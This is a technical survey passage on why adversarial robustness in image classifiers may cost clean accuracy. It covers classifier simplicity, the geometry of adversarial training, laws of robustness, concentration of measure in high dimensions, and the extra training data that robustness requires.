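The trade-off may arise because the models being trained are too simple to be both accurate and robust, even if a more complex classifier could be both. Nakkiran (2019) proposed this explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. Nakkiran assumes that robust classifiers exist because humans seem to classify images robustly. The paper constructs tasks in which no simple classifier achieves both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, but a more complex one does.

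### Tasks that defeat simple classifiers

In the first task, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of the $n$ coordinates of the input independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning that they output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

With $n = 40{,}000$, the average of the coordinates has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 0.005, so the sign of a plain sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. The adversary can shift the average by 0.5, which is 25 times its mean, so the plain sum's robust accuracy is practically zero. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on accuracy because it averages out. Rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding prevents the attack from working. A coordinate at 1 can fall only to 0.5, so rounding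 undoes every perturbation, and the rounded sum is 99.997% accurate under attack too.

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^\gamma \ge 1,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ depends on the radius but not on $n$. Suppose the classifier adds up $k$ coordinates. Its clean error is at least $0.49^k$, the probability that all of them are wrong. To be right under attack, the $k$ coordinates must favour the label by more than $\varepsilon$ on average, although their mean is only 0.02. The probability of this is at most $e^{-k(\varepsilon-0.02)^2/2}$. Both bounds shrink exponentially in $k$, so the robust accuracy is at most a fixed power of the clean error. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $\gamma$ is about 0.16, and a clean error of 1% limits robust accuracy to about 48%. The inequality is loose, since a clean error that low requires more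 than 13,000 coordinates, and their average would almost never exceed 0.5.

A small neural network could solve this task by rounding its inputs. In Nakkiran's harder second task, the input is a string $z$ of $n$ bits plus one extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$. The function $g$ is so complicated that no algorithm can predict it much better than chance in less than exponential time. Reading the extra coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy, but the adversary can overwrite it. A robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits, which is possible but takes exponential time.

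In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, every classifier faces the trade-off, however complex it is. Nakkiran's tasks prove that limiting a classifier's complexity can be enough to cause a trade-off. But the tasks are artificial, so they give no evidence about whether this happens with photographs.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

One way to test the explanation is to remove the limit on complexity and see how much accuracy robustness still costs. With two classes, a classifier is just the region $A$ of inputs to which it gives label 1. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write its robust error as

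$$R_{\text{rob}}(A) = R_{\text{clean}}(A) + \varepsilon\,\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \tfrac1\varepsilon\Big[\Pr(y=0,\ x \notin A,\ \text{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon) + \Pr(y=1,\ x \in A,\ \text{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon)\Big],$$

where $A^c$ is everything outside $A$. The last term of the first equation is the boundary error under another name. What Bungert and colleagues add is that $\text{Per}_\varepsilon$ behaves like a perimeter. The inputs it counts lie in a strip of width $\varepsilon$ on each side of the decision boundary. For small $\varepsilon$, the probability of landing there is about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary (its surface area, in higher dimensions), weighted by how dense the data are along it.

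Adversarial training over all possible classifiers therefore minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty on the size of the boundary. It straightens wiggles and rounds off corners when this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the ordinary error. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2022) studied the limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. They showed that, under some technical conditions, adversarial training in this limit picks a classifier with the smallest weighted boundary among those tied for the highest clean accuracy.

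### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded how far this penalty can move the boundary. Let $A_0$ be the region where the Bayes classifier answers 1, so that the edge of $A_0$ is the Bayes boundary, and let $A_\varepsilon$ be the corresponding region for a classifier with the lowest robust error. The Hausdorff distance between them is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region:

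$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) = \max\Big\{\sup_{x \in A_\varepsilon} \text{dist}(x, A_0),\ \sup_{x \in A_0} \text{dist}(x, A_\varepsilon)\Big\}.$$

Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that

$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth,} \\ C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if it is only Lipschitz.}\end{cases}$$

Under ℓ2, a boundary is smooth if its direction changes at a limited rate. A Lipschitz boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. The threshold between two unequal Gaussian classes is a smooth boundary, and it moves by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

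The square root comes from corners of the Bayes region. If the region is a wedge and a classifier rounds off its tip over a distance $r$, the boundary gets shorter by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the penalty by about $\varepsilon r$. The area removed is proportional to $r^2$, and within it the two class densities differ by an amount proportional to $r$, so the clean error rises by about $r^3$. Balancing the reduction in penalty against the increase in clean error gives a best $r$ proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

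An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, that factor is 0.999 at a radius of 8/255, so the bound was useless for images. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, but the constant $C$ does. In the smooth case it is proportional to $d$ if certain other features of the distribution stay fixed.

The theorem also assumes that each class has a continuous density and that at least one of the two densities is positive at every point. Near the Bayes boundary, the densities must change at a bounded rate, and their difference must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These assumptions exclude classes with an empty gap between them, such as the r-separated classes of Yang and colleagues, for which many boundaries are equally accurate.

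A second theorem covers classifiers chosen from $n$ sampled inputs. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it requires $n$ to be at least about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ for a Lipschitz boundary and $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for a smooth one. In only ten dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that means $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ samples. These numbers are sufficient and may not be necessary, but Morris and colleagues expect that any such result needs samples in every ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which already takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$, or $10^{10}$ in this example. The finite-data theorem therefore can't apply to 50,000 photographs in 3,072 dimensions. (ChatGPT 5.6 first supplied the proof of a lemma that extends this theorem to norms such as ℓ∞.)

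### From distance to lost accuracy

Morris and colleagues call the Hausdorff distance between two boundaries "geometric accuracy". This distance differs from the loss of clean accuracy, which depends on how many inputs lie between the boundaries and how strongly those inputs favour one label. The paper doesn't calculate this loss, but its assumptions allow a short derivation.

Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ be the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. Wherever the robust classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, it gives the less likely label, which costs $|\rho_1 - \rho_0|$ per unit of volume. The lost clean accuracy is therefore

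$$R_{\text{clean}}(A_\varepsilon) - R_{\text{clean}}(A_0) = \int_{\text{disagreement}} |\rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x)|\,dx.$$

The two densities are equal on the Bayes boundary and change at a bounded rate, so at distance $t$ from it they differ by at most $Mt$ for some constant $M$. Suppose the classifiers disagree only within distance $h$ of a boundary with surface area $S$. Then the loss is at most about

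$$\int_{-h}^{h} M|t|\,S\,dt = MSh^2.$$

For a smooth boundary, $h$ is of order $\varepsilon$, so the lost accuracy is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved the same rate for equal Gaussian classes. In the example with a 20% minority class and a mean of length 1, the most robust classifier loses 0.04 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 0.01 points at 0.05.

For a Lipschitz boundary, $h$ is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the same calculation gives a loss of order $\varepsilon$. A simpler argument gives the same bound. The most robust classifier has no more robust error than the Bayes classifier, so its clean error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most the Bayes classifier's boundary error, which is of order $\varepsilon$. The true loss can be smaller. In the wedge, for example, only the tip moves by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and rounding it adds about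 $r^3$, or $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, to the clean error.

If classifiers can have any shape and the classes blend gradually into each other, requiring robustness within a small enough radius reduces clean accuracy very little. Whether 8/255 is small enough for photographs depends on $M$ and $S$, which nobody has measured and which could be enormous in thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example with 101 features, the drop in clean accuracy stopped being negligible once the radius approached the size of the weak features.

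### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Real networks have a limited number of parameters, and fitting $n$ data points takes roughly $n$ of them by a classical rule of thumb. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many. Suppose the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that include random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error below $\sigma^2$ by some fixed amount, then with high probability

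$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant moderate therefore takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random signs. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres that makes the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before the data are drawn, therefore can't equal $+1$ on many inputs and $-1$ on many others. At least one of the two values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and the chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can produce roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

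This law concerns training error and the model's steepest slope anywhere, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new inputs and the balls around them. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these quantities "a fantastic open problem". They also note that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke's comparison with real data is openly speculative. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law suggests that a robust network needs between one and ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000 and suggest at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, more than any robust network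 had at the time. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would give only $6 \times 10^8$ parameters. The billion-parameter robust network of 2024 is larger than this lower figure but smaller than $10^{10}$, so it can't test the prediction.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution on a bounded space. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, which puts a kink in the network's function. At a typical point on one kink, the other units are locally linear and can't cancel the change in slope, so a small Lipschitz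 constant limits that change at every kink, however large the weights are. Shmalo concludes that a network with $m$ units needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The limit on weights is still necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with huge weights that violate the law.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the open problem by showing that a sufficiently smooth function that fits its training data below the noise level must have a higher robust error on new data than on the training data. This follows mainly because no function can have a test error below the noise. The paper's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$, which for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions is about 1.004 times an unspecified constant, so the bound gives almost no information about how robust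 image classifiers can be.

A classifier only has to keep the right label inside each ball, which can take far fewer parameters than the law suggests. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count the parameters a ReLU network needs to label any $n$ points correctly throughout a ball around each. The number depends on $s$, the ball's radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When $s$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough, the same as without robustness. Larger $s$ requires more parameters, and some datasets require a first layer of at least $s^2\min(n-1, d)$ units. At the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, $s$ is about 0.3 and this minimum is about 280 units, far fewer than typical image networks have. Ordinary networks can fit their training images robustly, so the difficulty must be in classifying new images robustly.

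### Networks that must be robust on new inputs

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that robustness on new inputs can require exponentially more parameters than robustness on the training set. About $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to robustly label $n$ well-separated training points in $d$ dimensions. But for some tasks, any ReLU network whose size is less than exponential in $d$ has a robust test error above a fixed constant, even though the classes are well separated and a linear classifier labels every clean input correctly.

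Their construction uses the same device as Nakkiran's second task. The first $d-1$ coordinates form a grid with $K$ positions along each side, and each grid point has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can determine the label from that coordinate alone. An adversary can set that coordinate to 1/2 with a tiny change, so a robust network must recover the label from the grid position. Because the labels are arbitrary, the network must in effect store almost the whole table of labels. With $K = 10$ and $d = 10$, the table has a billion entries. A network's number of parameters limits how many different tables it can represent, so for at least some tables the network must be exponentially large.

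If the inputs lie on a surface with only $k$ dimensions, the required size is exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$. That could make a large difference for images. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST digits from 784 dimensions to about 10.

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are at fault. Their theorem doesn't establish this for photographs, whose labels are far from arbitrary. The same paper proves that some separated classes require exponentially large networks even for clean accuracy, yet networks of ordinary size label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Such worst-case bounds can therefore greatly overestimate the network size that images require.

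Experiments suggest that limited capacity explains only part of the trade-off. Larger networks are usually more robust, but *GRAPE* (2026) describes an earlier study in which extra parameters didn't always help and shrinking the last stage of a network sometimes made it more robust. Wang, Li and colleagues made gains by scaling up on ImageNet, but their largest networks were also trained on far more images, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

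## Does high dimension rule out classifiers that are both accurate and robust?

A larger network would not help if the geometry of high-dimensional space put almost every input close to an error. In 2018, several groups proved that this happens for certain distributions. But their theorems assume that inputs fill the space far more evenly than photographs seem to, and some do not apply to a classifier that makes no clean errors.

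### Why a small error region lies close to almost everything

A vector of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, but its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 1. Suppose a classifier errs on every point more than 2.33 from the centre along one particular direction. These points form a half-space that holds 1% of the probability. Half of all points lie within 2.33 of it, which is only 4% of a typical point's length, and 99% lie within 4.65. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions a region with even a small share of the probability can lie close to almost every point.

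No other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther away. In the plane, a disc gains less area than any other shape of equal size when both grow by the same width. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this older fact to introduce the Gaussian version, in which, as in the proof by Dobriban and colleagues, the half-space gains the least probability. A half-space that ends at position $a$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, and growing it by $\varepsilon$ raises this to $\Phi(a+\varepsilon)$. For a standard Gaussian and ℓ2 changes, every classifier therefore satisfies

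$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(R_{\text{clean}}) + \varepsilon\big).$$

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applied to the region where the classifier errs.

| Clean error | Least robust error at ε = 1 | Least robust error at ε = 2 | Radius at which it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 1.28 |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | 3.09 |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.3% | 4.75 |

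Reducing the clean error ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the radius at which an adversary can cause errors on half the points.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula and matters only for judging whether a radius is small. A radius of 2.33 is over 40% of a typical point's length in 30 dimensions, but 4% in 3,072.

The inequality uses the error-region definition, which compares the prediction with the true label of the perturbed point. It also holds for the benchmark definition if each class has its own standard Gaussian distribution, because it then applies to each class separately. For the two equal Gaussian classes discussed earlier, with a clean error of 15.9% and a radius of 0.5, the inequality gives a lower bound of $\Phi(-1+0.5) = 30.9\%$, which is exactly the lowest robust error possible.

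### Spheres, cubes and generated images

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, with inputs spread uniformly over spheres of radii 1 and 1.3. They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$, where $p$ is the accuracy on that sphere and $n$ is the dimension. With 500 dimensions and 1% error, this bound is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Three quite different networks came close to the best distance possible for their error rates. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

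*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the argument to any concentrated distribution. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of points that can lie farther than $b$ from a region holding at least half the probability. If a classifier's clean error exceeds $\alpha(b)$, its robust error at radius $b$ exceeds one half.

To see why, suppose the robust error were at most one half. The safe region, meaning the points farther than $b$ from every error, would then have probability at least one half. Enlarging it by $b$ would cover all but $\alpha(b)$ of the space, so the enlarged region would overlap the error region. Some safe point would then be within $b$ of an error, which contradicts the definition of the safe region.

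The theorem applies when the input's coordinates are independent and the adversary may replace a limited number of them. If a classifier has 1% clean error on inputs with 3,072 such coordinates, an adversary who can replace 128 of them (about 4%) can bring its robust error to 50%. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies a similar geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

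In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) allowed any distribution on a sphere or cube whose density has an upper limit. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class on the unit cube, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns that class at most half the cube, the class's robust error under ℓ2 is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

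With $U = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is over 99.9%, although opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube are 55 apart.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns Gaussian vectors into images, as many image generators do. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the classifier gives no label to more than half the images, then the share of images whose predicted label can change within distance $\eta$ is at least

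$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. The Gaussian vectors have a typical length of about $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the images are scaled to match and $L$ stays fixed, $2L$ becomes small relative to the typical length of an image as $d$ grows.

This result doesn't depend on clean error, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, and it would apply to people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with very many input dimensions can describe natural images.

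### What happens at zero clean error

For a standard Gaussian, the isoperimetric bound on robust error falls to zero as clean error does. Gilmer and colleagues found a network that similarly avoids the limit set by their own bound, by reaching zero clean error. It squares weighted sums of the coordinates and adds the results, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. When they trained it on unlimited fresh points, the ellipsoid fitted between the two spheres, leaving no errors for an adversary to find. When they trained it on only a million points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but the ellipsoid still crossed the spheres in places and adversarial examples remained.

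*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs much less data for the same spheres. Random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost all about $r\sqrt2$ apart. The method links two points if the distance between them is at most a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$, so nearly all the inner points are linked to each other and the outer ones are isolated. A new point's links therefore show which sphere it lies on, and a small perturbation doesn't change them.

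The inequality also gives no reason to sacrifice clean accuracy, because it allows lower robust error as clean error falls. Gilmer and colleagues point out that on the spheres, reducing clean error is the only way to gain much robustness. Among image classifiers, by contrast, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench makes slightly more clean errors than the ordinary network listed there, yet it withstands attack on most images while the ordinary one fails on all of them. The ordinary network's clean errors alone therefore can't explain its lack of robustness.

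### How images fill their space

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which weakens the bound. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to stretched Gaussians. Under ℓ2, the extended inequality divides $\varepsilon$ by the standard deviation along the longest axis. If that standard deviation is 10, a classifier with 1% clean error and a radius of 2.33 can have a robust error as low as 1.8% instead of 50%. Robust error is lowest when the errors are all at one end of the longest axis.

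Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the MNIST images of handwritten digits, yet the average ℓ2 distance from an image to it is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network mislabelled 0.7% of the images, and its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Concentration of measure therefore can't explain why that network's errors were so close.

The bounds are especially weak under ℓ∞. For a standard Gaussian, Prescott and colleagues obtain the same formula as under ℓ2, except that $\varepsilon$ is the change allowed in each coordinate. An adversary who may move every coordinate by a tenth of its standard deviation raises the least possible robust error only from 1% to 1.3%, because whether a point is misclassified can depend on a single coordinate. On the cube, if each of ten classes is uniform over a tenth of the volume and the classifier assigns a tenth of the volume to each class,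 the sharper form of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives a lower bound of only about 13% on robust error at a radius of 8/255.

The upper limit on density is an equally important assumption. If a class used only half of each coordinate's range, its density would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the ℓ2 formula above would give no guarantee for radii below about 18, far above the customary 0.5. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so classes of photographs probably fill a much smaller fraction of the cube than in this example. Zhao likewise cautions that real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

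Shafahi and colleagues show that dimension alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels multiplies the dimension by $b^2$. They prove that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of $b$, as does the image's ℓ2 norm, so the enlarged digits are fundamentally no easier to attack. MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072, both with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs. Their experiment can't distinguish a limit on all classifiers from weaknesses in the networks they trained.

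### Measured limits for image datasets

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure concentration in real images. They searched for a region that holds at least a chosen share of the images but gains as few others as possible when it grows by $\varepsilon$. A classifier that erred only in that region would have robust accuracy equal to the share of images outside the expanded region, so concentration permits at least that much robust accuracy. They searched only among simple shapes, such as everything outside a set of boxes, because a complicated shape could fit chance features of the sample.

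For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this approach showed that concentration permits a robust accuracy of about 82%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and raised the figure to over 93%. The best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% under attack, so concentration accounts for only part of its errors. But the search doesn't produce a classifier, and training might never find one whose errors all lie in such a half-space.

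*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the hypothetical errors more realistic by requiring them to fall largely on images with doubtful labels, as the errors of trained networks do. This lowered the estimated limits for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested. The lower limits assume that classifiers make this kind of error, so they don't apply to every possible classifier.

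The generator-based bound also allows substantial robustness. Using an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that an adversary can change any classifier's prediction on a quarter of the images with a perturbation at most a tenth as long as a typical image. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2% of that length was enough. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, a tenth of the length is about 2.8, more than five times the customary ℓ2 radius.

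### When data occupy a tiny part of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robust classification generally requires data that occupy very little volume. They call such data "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. An input is safe only if it lies more than $\varepsilon$ inside the region with its label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far inside. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about $10^{-140}$ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 0.1. Most of the data in at least one class must therefore fit into a tiny fraction of the region the classifier assigns to it.

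Small volume doesn't guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. If each class has all but a share $\delta$ of its inputs in its own region, and at most a share $\gamma$ within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$. This condition resembles the r-separation of Yang and colleagues but allows a few exceptions.

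One of their examples uses a sphere, where the earlier theorems seemed most discouraging. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point $P$, measured along the surface, and its density rises without limit towards $P$. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes perfectly. An adversary who can move points by up to 0.01 can push a tenth of class 1 across it, which gives a robust error of about 5%. In high dimensions, moving the boundary slightly outward removes nearly all of this error and adds almost no errors on class 2, because nearly all of that class lies about a quarter of the way round the sphere from $P$. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply because the density of class 1 has no upper limit.

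Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are concentrated, as they define the term, because people classify them robustly. They didn't measure the volume that image classes occupy, so their result shows how a robust classifier for photographs could exist, but doesn't prove that one does.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) examines a different dimension, that of the set of all inputs a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. The researchers argue that if this set spreads through nearly all of image space, every photograph must lie close to it, including photographs of other classes.

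To sample the set, they started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient ascent until the network was confident enough. They estimated the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which tend to be more nearly equal in higher dimensions. This method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous.

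| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Real full-size photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| Accepted by CLIP at full size | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

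CLIP's full-size inputs have 150,528 coordinates. Its estimates were about as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, those with higher attacked accuracy tended to have accepted sets of lower dimension by both measures. The study plots this negative correlation but gives no coefficient. A group of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern when dimension was measured by the participation ratio. The distance from random noise to the accepted set also grew as the set's dimension fell. For the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

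The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the lack of robustness, because the networks also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both. The causal argument relies on a simplified model in which the accepted set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50. Even at 3,072 dimensions, the distance is about 7, four times as far as an adversary with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can move an image, so the model doesn't explain why attacks at that radius succeed.

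The sampling method may also produce some of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, gradient ascent can stop after a tiny change, leaving the samples close to the noise they started from. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060, so high measured dimension could be partly a result of poor robustness. One could test whether high dimension causes poor robustness by training networks of the same design on the same data, lowering the dimension of the accepted sets in some of them, and comparing their accuracy under attack, but the study did not do this.

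## Does learning from limited data cause the loss of clean accuracy?

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, as it does for well-separated classes, and still be impossible to learn from 50,000 photographs. Learning a robust classifier may take more examples than learning an accurate one, and robust training on too few examples may lower clean accuracy. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since a shortage of data might leave a network fragile but no less accurate on clean images.

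### How many more examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved the first claim for two equally common Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ scatter around $y\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The mean $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to estimate $\theta$.

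A single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the input by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For 99% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, the learner can average about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ such products. No algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples the expected robust accuracy of any classifier is close to one half. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls this kind of difference in the number of examples needed a sample complexity gap.

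For example, when $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$, and each coordinate of $\theta$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the classifier built from one example has a clean accuracy of about 99.7%, but its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is only about 28%. Raising robust accuracy above 99% takes five examples at this radius and about 15 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The errors in a one-example estimate mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 coordinates of a clean input, but they don't cancel under attack because the adversary gains from the size of every weight, including the part that is only noise.

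The lower bound comes from the learner's limited knowledge of future inputs. After $n$ examples, its best forecast for the positive class is a Gaussian distribution around some centre $z$, and for the negative class the same distribution around $-z$. The coordinates of $z$ typically have size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which is small when data are few. If no coordinate is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, the adversary can subtract $z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two forecasts then coincide, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

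In this model, gaining robustness does not lower clean accuracy. The average of the examples, which gives robustness, also has higher clean accuracy than a classifier based on a single example, so a shortage of data lowers only robust accuracy.

The size of the gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, much like Nakkiran's first task. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs just one example. Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are black or white, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed to be robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

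In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack but only 47% of the test images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. Both results fit the first claim.

### No Free Robustness

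The gap can be far larger than $\sqrt d$. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a theorem they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples $n$, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- For each problem, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every problem.
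- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

With $n = 50{,}000$, the construction uses 23 coordinates. Each of the first 22 is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, which gives 4,194,304 combinations. A table $\phi$ assigns a label to each combination, and every possible table defines one problem in the family. The last coordinate equals $\delta\phi$ for some tiny $\delta$, so its sign is the label.

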